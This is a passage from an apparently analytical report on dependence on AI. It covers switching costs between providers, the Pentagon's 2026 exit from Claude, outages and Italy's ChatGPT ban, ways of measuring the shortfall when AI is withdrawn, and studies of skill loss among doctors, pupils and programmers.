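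In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Models with openly published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) grew to about a third of usage by late 2025. The Chinese developer MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in one quarter, which the researchers took as a sign of "low switching friction". They also found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals, and attributed this to a good fit between the model and those users' needs.

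Several of the researchers work for OpenRouter, whose business is to make switching easy. Its customers have connected their software to an interface that works with every model, so they have already done part of the work of switching. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model would face much higher switching costs than these developers.

Surveys can reach people who use chatbots directly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. They concluded that switching costs are negligible because users can open another browser tab. But they recruited mainly through technology forums such as Reddit, where people are unusually likely to try new tools. Opening a second account is also easier than giving up the first, which may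 hold years of conversations. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users asked about a 25% price rise, 20% said they would move to a competitor, 44% said they would keep their plan, and most of the others said they would choose a cheaper one.

Organisations often use several models too. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which most organisations did so. Using several models reduces lock-in only if one could take over another's work. If the invented office used one supplier to read claim files and another to draft letters, and had built agents around each, it could be locked in to both.

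Taboga takes the opposite view from Awan and colleagues, citing an earlier study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models, which customers can use only through a provider, processed about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Taboga argues that customers paid the extra for reliability, for integration with other software and to avoid migration costs.

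The price gap is weak evidence of migration costs. Taboga describes switching on OpenRouter as relatively frictionless, and if that is right, migration costs explain little of the gap there. The missing 10% of performance may matter a great deal to a programmer who would otherwise spend an afternoon correcting mistakes. Taboga also reports that some customers refuse open models because they want a supplier they can hold responsible, a preference about quality in the broad sense.

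Taboga's more recent figures show that customers can switch providers. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, the share of tokens going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Yet those models' weekly traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while total traffic grew much faster. Their share could have fallen even if few existing customers left, as long as most new work went to other models. To find out how much existing work moved, researchers would need to follow the same customers over time and record where each old task goes when a cheaper model appears.

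### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense was ordered to leave an AI provider, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how long an exit takes. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The two sides then fell out over the contract. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted restrictions on uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the software be available for "all lawful purposes".

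At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving away from Anthropic's products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

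Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor spoke only of "months". The Reuters report, published in Air Force Times, also said that developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and that some staff went back to querying datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Claude Code to build some of the prompts and workflows in its Maven Smart System, which helps militaries analyse intelligence and target weapons. It would have to rebuild parts of the software.

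Some of the delay was deliberate. Staff kept using Claude to create new workflows, and one federal agency planned to move slowly because its chief information officer expected a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to another provider and leaving in a way that would let them return quickly. Uncertainty about whether an exit is permanent can therefore raise its cost, because some customers prepare for both outcomes. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), which weakened the case for waiting.

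On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The exit took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than the deadline allowed. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean account of the BBC report, 정 (2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

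There are conflicting accounts of Claude's use in Maven. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that the Corps decided in March not to use Claude in Maven, and Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said that people were still using Claude to analyse data in the week before the October announcement, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). A summary in BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) describes Maven as the system through which the Pentagon had used Claude for intelligence analysis. Perhaps the main Maven workflows moved early while some users kept access to Claude. It is also unclear what Michael's 90% measured. If it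 was a share of systems, the remaining 10% could have included the most heavily used or the hardest to replace.

Michael had a reason to present the move as a success, and the contractors had reasons to emphasise its difficulty. The whole exit took about half as long as Saunders's range for certification alone, which suggests that a powerful customer with a firm deadline can leave faster than its suppliers expect. The seven-month figure measures only time. Michael didn't say how much money was spent, and the output lost while staff used Excel or rebuilt their agents is harder to estimate.

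Comparisons of the old and new tools do not fill that gap. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster. But in March an IT contractor had called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a personal Claude subscription at home would take four hours on government systems. Those systems lacked API access and the means to build agents, so the difference may have little to do with the choice of model.

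The case also does not show whether the Pentagon was locked in under the earlier decision rule. The Pentagon left Claude because of a dispute over control, so it never had to decide whether a better or cheaper model would have justified the cost of switching. It replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so its experience measures the cost of leaving one provider and reveals very little about doing without AI altogether.

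Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several models should make the next change of provider easier, provided that staff keep their agents and tests in a form that works with more than one.

### Models that customers can download

Customers can download a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek R1, and run it themselves. Switching to another model can still be expensive, because a company that has trained the first one further on its own data would have to repeat that training on the replacement and test the result.

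But if a model's weights are open, leaving it could be very expensive while its developer has little power to exploit that expense. Anthropic could withdraw Claude or raise its price, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using that version whatever its developer does. A company that rents the model from a hosting firm can move to another host that offers the same weights. Taboga points out that because no single vendor sets the price, it is tied to the cost of renting computing hardware. The developer still controls future versions, and any hidden flaw in the weights remains until the company replaces them.

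## Testing what happens when AI is taken away

The most direct way to measure dependence on AI is to remove it and count what people still get done. Sometimes AI becomes unavailable because a service fails or a regulator bans it. Organisations can also run planned drills, and researchers can randomly choose people or tasks to go without AI. Where nobody will switch the AI off, economists ask people how much money they would accept to give it up.

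A withdrawal test has to remove every AI system, because caseworkers who lose Claude and open ChatGPT reveal only the cost of changing provider.

### The two parts of a shortfall

Suppose the invented benefits office switches off its AI for a month. Its 100 caseworkers decided 7,000 cases a month before they had AI and 10,000 with it. Without it, the same people now decide 4,500. The shortfall is 5,500 cases, and it has two parts:

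10,000 − 4,500 = (10,000 − 7,000) + (7,000 − 4,500)

5,500 = 3,000 + 2,500

The 3,000 cases are a benefit of using AI, which the office would lose without it even if its caseworkers were as capable as ever. Only the other 2,500 are evidence of erosion, because the office could handle them before it adopted AI and no longer can without it.

The overall fall of 55% is a poor measure of erosion. If AI had raised output from 7,000 cases to 14,000 and the caseworkers had kept all their skills, withdrawal would still cut output by 50%, leaving the office no worse off than before it had AI. The second part can also be negative, because caseworkers who had learned from the AI's explanations might now decide 7,400 cases unaided, 400 more than they used to.

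The calculation needs the figure of 7,000, which the office can measure directly only before it adopts AI. An office that kept no record could substitute the figure from a similar office that never adopted AI. Without a baseline, a withdrawal test gives only the total.

The same problem affects experiments that compare people working with and without AI today, because erosion makes AI look more productive than it is. If a researcher randomised access in the invented office now, AI would appear to add 5,500 cases a month. It has really added 3,000, and the other 2,500 appear because the caseworkers have become worse at working without it.

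### What to hold constant

The comparison between 7,000 and 4,500 is fair only if little else has changed, starting with staff numbers. If the office had cut its staff from 100 to 80 and each caseworker had kept their old speed, it would decide 5,600 cases without AI. The office would have lost the capacity to decide 1,400 cases, even though no caseworker had become less skilled. It should therefore report output per caseworker as well as the total.

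Cases may also have become harder. If the average case now takes 25% longer to decide by hand than it did before the office had AI, the old staff would manage only 7,000 ÷ 1.25 = 5,600 of today's cases. The benefit forgone would then be 4,400 cases, and the capacity lost would be 1,100, less than half the first estimate. To check whether cases have become harder, the office can give caseworkers a sample of old files they don't remember.

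The test should also measure quality, because people can keep up their speed by checking less. Experienced staff should review some decisions from before and during the test without knowing which are which. The office should also record overtime, which can hide a shortfall.

Time to adjust is the hardest condition to get right. Caseworkers who have just lost AI may not know where the paper forms are, even if they could decide claims well once they found them. A preregistered laboratory experiment in 2026 gives some idea of this effect. Researchers randomly assigned 71 undergraduates at a US university to do verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and writing tasks without AI, with ChatGPT, or after being promised ChatGPT and then losing access through a staged technical fault.

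In the preliminary results, students who had expected ChatGPT and lost it wrote less and took longer than students who had never expected it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that they were less skilled to begin with, and a single session is too short for skills to fade. Losing expected access can therefore, by itself, push performance below the unaided level. The researchers then offered everyone help from a supposedly advanced AI model that gave wrong answers, and the students who had lost access were more likely to accept those answers. An office might therefore make more mistakes just after it regains access to AI, and should keep checking decisions for some time after a test ends. The study had 71 people across three groups, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

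### Recovery time

Recovery time is how long performance takes to return to its pre-AI level after withdrawal. In the invented office it is nine months. This is a separate measure from the initial drop, because two offices that both fall to 4,500 cases can take very different amounts of time to recover. One may return to 7,000 within two weeks, once its staff have found the old forms and remembered the procedure. The other may have to recruit and train people first.

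The backlog depends on both measures. If output in the invented office rose steadily from 4,500 to 7,000 cases a month over the nine months, it would average 1,250 a month below the old rate, for a total shortfall of 11,250 cases. With a recovery time of half a month, the shortfall would be 625 cases. Neither total includes the 3,000 cases a month that AI had added, which the office doesn't regain.

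A one-month drill is too short to measure a recovery that takes nine months. The office could keep one team without AI until it works at its old rate again. If the test ends before then, the office could report that the team had not yet recovered. A provider's record of an incident measures only how long the service was down, which may be just a few hours.

### Drills and randomised removal

To run a drill, the invented office could pick 20 of its 100 caseworkers at random and take away their AI for a month. At the office's average rates, these 20 would have decided 1,400 cases a month before AI was introduced, 2,000 with it and 900 after losing it. The office would compare them with the other 80 caseworkers, who keep AI, over the same month so that a seasonal rush of claims would not distort the result. Urgent claims could go to a separate queue where AI stays on, as long as the office compares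 only ordinary claims.

The drill would be too easy if the team could pass its hardest files to colleagues who still have AI, or even ask them for advice, because in a real failure nobody would have AI. Advance notice also makes it easier. A drill announced a month ahead measures how well staff can prepare, and an unannounced one is closer to a real outage, so the office might need both.

Researchers who rely on volunteers have a further problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a study in which experienced open-source programmers submitted tasks, and it randomly marked each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". In this first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second study that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

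By then, many programmers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks marked "AI disallowed". Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

The results therefore leave out much of the work in which AI probably helps most. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI speeds up such work.

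Unwillingness to work without AI is evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show whether skills have faded. A programmer might hold back a task because AI would do it in two hours instead of twenty, or because they no longer remember how to do it. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI, and partly to its own decision to cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It is considering shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from choosing tasks strategically, but might discourage even more of them from taking part. Task selection would be less of a problem in the invented office, because its caseworkers take the next case in the queue.

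### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks and affected people who had not volunteered to lose access. Economists compared them with people in neighbouring countries who could still use ChatGPT. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected countries from the change in Italy.

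*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the four working days before the ban with the four after. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how likely users were to produce something on a given day. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to do so in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. But Italian users also became less likely to close issues, the entries in which programmers list bugs and other jobs to do. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found a significant drop in software releases in the first two working days. The result evidently depends a good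 deal on which kind of output is measured.

The result can also depend on how long the test lasts. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output of new projects, code changes and requests to merge code by 6.4%, and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. Novices lost the most output, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that they gained. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a window because programmers design, write, test and revise their code in cycles. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different control countries and output measures, so the window length may not explain the whole disagreement.

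Both studies probably understate the effect of a complete withdrawal. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped after the ban, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they were unlikely to have changed the results much.

Neither study is good evidence about skill erosion, because ChatGPT had been out for only four months when Italy banned it. Hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program in that time, so the 6.4% almost entirely reflects the loss of ChatGPT's help rather than lost skill. An identical ban today could have a much larger effect, but researchers would need a pre-AI baseline to tell how much of the difference came from better AI and how much from weaker skills.

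Share prices reacted more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. But share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, including the chance that a ban will last or spread, so the drop doesn't measure how much work staff failed to do in April.

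### What short outages miss

Outages are much more common than bans, and some of the most precise evidence about them comes from stock markets, which record every trade. SMU, a university in Singapore, describes a study by Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue which found that trading volume on US exchanges fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies with recent news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) examined retail investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that volume dropped by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3% during outages. The result held when outages shorter than half an hour were excluded, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

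These figures are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT when they trade, but not that anyone had become unable to trade without it. An investor who wants a summary of an earnings report may wait an hour and place the same order.

If workers wait for a failed AI system to come back, measurements can understate or overstate their dependence on it. If the AI in the invented office failed for two hours, caseworkers might return phone calls until it came back and catch up on claims later in the week. The office would appear not to depend on AI at all if measured by its monthly total, which would still be 10,000, and completely dependent if measured by its output during the failure, which might be zero. Neither measurement would show that the office can decide 4,500 cases a month unaided, because the caseworkers didn't try to decide claims without the AI.

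Some people postpone work even when they know the AI will be unavailable for days. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid language models for four working days. The participants wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted to use one. A graduate student who had been "putting things off" planned to start on them after the study, and also stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another participant gave up organising information. An English teacher took much longer than expected to prepare materials, and had to rearrange the working day or stay late.

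Oh and colleagues interpret these gaps as signs that people have reorganised their work around AI, not that their skills have declined. But all ten participants said that language models had hindered their learning or skills, and a junior developer described being unable to catch a bug. The study can't determine whether skills declined, because nobody had tested the participants before they began using AI. The researchers also selected people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, so the findings don't describe workers in general. One participant would have refused to join if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days. METR encountered the same kind of selection problem.

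Some losses take longer than four days to appear. An office can manage a week without AI on work its most experienced caseworkers know, then discover at the annual reassessment of claims that nobody remembers the procedure. A shortage of trained staff may not matter until somebody retires. A test should therefore last at least one full cycle of the work or include samples of rare tasks.

Accidental outages also tend to happen at unusual times. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, disruptions to Claude in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. If the invented office lost its AI during a rush of claims, it should compare that day with other busy days when the AI worked, because comparing it with a quiet day would give the wrong answer.

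According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), natural experiments such as bans are more realistic than designed ones, but researchers have less control over them and often lack data on individual tasks. The invented office already logs each case, so it could learn more from an outage than most outside researchers can.

### When the backup fails too

Paying for a second AI provider may not protect an organisation from withdrawal, because several providers can fail at once. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed during the same morning. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

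ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic confirmed errors in Claude at 6:23 a.m. Pacific Time, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the problem ended at 9:16. From about 7:43 to 8:17, a routing error also kept some users out of ChatGPT. An office that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as a backup could have lost both for those 34 minutes. Parts of Grok were also down for about three and a half hours.

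SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies also depended on the site. Xinhua noted the next day that no public information had confirmed a common cause for the three failures, and their timing alone can't prove one.

OpenAI (2026) traced nearly seven hours of trouble with ChatGPT and its other services on July 23 to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Services had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks disrupted them again. A backup AI that ran on the same part of that network could have failed at the same time.

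Suppose each of two AI suppliers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about one hour a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, they will be down together about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. A contract with the second supplier costs the same in both cases. Even when the suppliers share no equipment, customers switching away from a failed service may overload the other.

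Google's Gemini largely kept working that September morning, so a second provider can help if it runs on separate infrastructure. To check this, the hypothetical office could ask both suppliers which data centres and networks they use, then switch off the first and run a full day's cases through the second. If both failed, the office could count on deciding only the 4,500 cases a month that its caseworkers can handle without AI.

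### What people would want to be paid

Economists value goods that people get free or cheaply by estimating willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give a thing up. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 1,900 US users of AI in March 2026, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. It used the share who accepted at each price to estimate the average payment users would want. Because the question covered all AI tools, it concerns dependence on the technology rather than on a particular provider.

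Users valued their access at a mean of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025, but the median was only about $11. The mean is higher because of a minority of users. About 12% refused even $500, and the calculation values their access at exactly $500, so they contribute 0.12 × 500 = $60, roughly half of the mean. Nobody offered them more, so how much they would want is unknown. The share who refused $500 is more informative about dependence than either average.

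No money changed hands, so people may have answered differently than they would have acted. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), had compared the general method with experiments that paid people to give up Facebook, and found similar results. That is somewhat reassuring, although losing Facebook rarely stops people from doing their jobs. Some things can be put off for a month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year.

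Willingness to accept can't separate the two parts of a shortfall. Someone may ask for $200 because AI saves them hours of tedious work they could still do themselves, or because they can no longer do that work. Willingness to accept also leaves out losses that fall on others. A caseworker in the invented office earns the same salary whether the office decides 10,000 cases or 4,500, so they might give up AI for $20 even though thousands of claimants would wait longer for their money.

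## Measuring loss of human skill

Before the hypothetical benefits office adopted AI, each of its 100 caseworkers decided 70 cases a month. The same caseworkers now decide 45 each when they work without AI. Unless the cases have become harder, they have lost unaided skill, which is how well a person performs a task without AI, compared with a suitable baseline. An office can also lose skill because its recruits never learn the work, or because it stops teaching the work to anyone. People often call all three "deskilling", but each takes a different kind of study to detect.

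### Three kinds of loss

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses terms that Berzin and Topol introduced for medicine. Deskilling is the erosion of an ability someone already has. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. Another of their terms, mis-skilling, means learning something wrong from faulty AI output. A profession can also stop training people in a skill. In the invented office, a caseworker with 15 years' experience may forget the rules on disability claims, a recruit may never learn them because the AI proposes every decision, and managers may cancel the course that teaches them.

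| Loss | Comparison that can detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced person loses a skill | The same people's unaided performance before and after they start using AI | Something else may have changed in the meantime |
| A learner never acquires it | Learners whom researchers randomly assign to work with or without AI, then test without it | Most trials are short |
| A profession stops training people in it | People who trained before and after AI arrived, at the same stage of their careers | The two cohorts may differ in other ways |

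A before-and-after comparison can't detect never-skilling, because recruits start with almost no skill and their unaided scores will rise even if AI slows the rise. A trial with novices is poor evidence about experts. Cohort comparisons include only people who trained, so they would miss a profession training half as many juniors to the same standard. Researchers would have to count the trainees to detect that.

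Usage data can't replace any of these designs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap": AI companies' logs cover enormous numbers of people using skills they already have, but don't show whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure skill formation, but only in small groups.

### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland for three months before and three months after the introduction of an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the screen. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all of them had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and that they had the system on some days but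 not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from both periods. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

Nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors to the two periods, so AI may not have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed between the periods in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions, did not fall significantly. Sánchez adds that the season or a longer trend could have contributed. Workload is another possible cause, because in the second period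 the doctors performed AI-assisted examinations on top of the 648 unaided ones. If that made them busier, they may have rushed and found less.

These objections make the one-fifth figure an uncertain estimate of AI's effect, but they don't show that the doctors kept their skill. Advanced lesions are uncommon, for instance, so a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in finding them.

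A larger study in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

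The Polish and Norwegian papers share an author, Yuichi Mori, a physician at the University of Oslo, and their results may be compatible. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than forgetting, and the Polish researchers suspected that regular exposure left doctors "less motivated, less focused". A simpler explanation for the Norwegian result may be that the experienced doctors paid AI little attention and never came to rely on it, since it did not raise their detection rate even while they had it.

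The Norwegian study could also have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as steep as the one in the Polish study, where the ratio was 0.69, though the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian study also had little data on some of the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

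Both studies cover only months. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, which looked at accountants who had used an automated system (without AI) for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is one case with no control group, but it is closer than a three-month clinic study to the long-term loss of skill that people worry AI will cause.

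### What learners fail to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths without AI, some had a chatbot that would give them the answer, and some had an AI tutor that offered hints designed by teachers. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises the results. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor caused no such loss.

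The 17% gap arose because the pupils learned less than classmates who did the same practice unaided, not because they lost mathematics they already knew, so it is a case of never-skilling. Practice scores did not show how much pupils had learned, since even the tutor's large advantage in practice did not carry over into the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Lenharo, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, since some people spent up to 11 minutes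 writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show how much either group would have remembered a month later. The experiment also shows how hard it has become to find a control group that doesn't use AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of participants who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without that kind of supervision, scores recorded as "unaided" may come from people who used AI.

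In short trials, a drop in effort can also look like a lack of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults work on fractions, some of them with an AI assistant that had been given the answers. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%. But the trial excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. A second trial, with 585 people, screened everyone before introducing the AI. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant.

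People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, but the AI group had missed some practice. In the first trial, it also skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant. Students in another experiment were similarly annoyed when they expected ChatGPT and didn't get it.

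Classroom studies from 2026 cover longer periods. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students in a course on mathematical proof got early access to AI support, while 78 others had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, but in the next exam, taken without AI, the two groups averaged 69.95 and 71.52, a difference that could be due to chance. Strömberg and colleagues tracked 26,811 secondary students in China over 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports their estimates that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it might have got lower marks anyway. Still, the study is the best available sign that the losses found in short trials can last.

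### When people learn from AI

The most important contrary evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, while their employers introduced an AI system in 2020 and 2021. During each chat, the system suggested replies that the agent could use or ignore. Agents with AI solved 15% more problems an hour on average, with a 36% gain for the least skilled and no gain for the most skilled.

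The software sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. These outages are more informative than most, because an agent in a live chat can't postpone the work until the AI comes back. Chats during outages were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents had AI. If agents had relied on the system without learning from it, these chats should have been at least as long as before. The gain was very small for agents who lost the system after one month and larger for those who lost it after three. Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely kept a gain.

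The size of the effect is doubtful. The estimates for outages are larger than the 10% to 15% for periods when the system was working, which makes little sense if AI helps at all. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats during them may have been easier. The outage data also measure only how long a chat lasted, not whether the customer's problem was solved. The finding that the effect grows with exposure is harder to dismiss, because the analysis adjusts for each agent's time in the job.

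Students can learn more with AI too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a random half use AI, which was usually ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays unaided. Unlike most trials, this one capped study time and retested people after a delay.

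Experience seems to affect how well people work unaided after using AI, but not in a consistent direction. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had adults complete a workplace task with or without AI, then explain the cause of the problem to their boss unaided. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI. They also cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'.

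### Whether AI replaces the effort or guides it

A chatbot that gives answers harmed pupils in Turkey and helped undergraduates in the United States, so the tool alone can't explain the results. How people use it seems to matter more. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of programmers who had AI and sorted most of these programmers into six groups.

| How programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
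|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

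Programmers who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write their essay submitted better work on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later.

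These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials they come from, because participants chose how to use the AI. Programmers who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The groups are also small. Contractor and Reyes's essay delegators made up 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten students. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned the type of help. The version that withheld answers did no harm.

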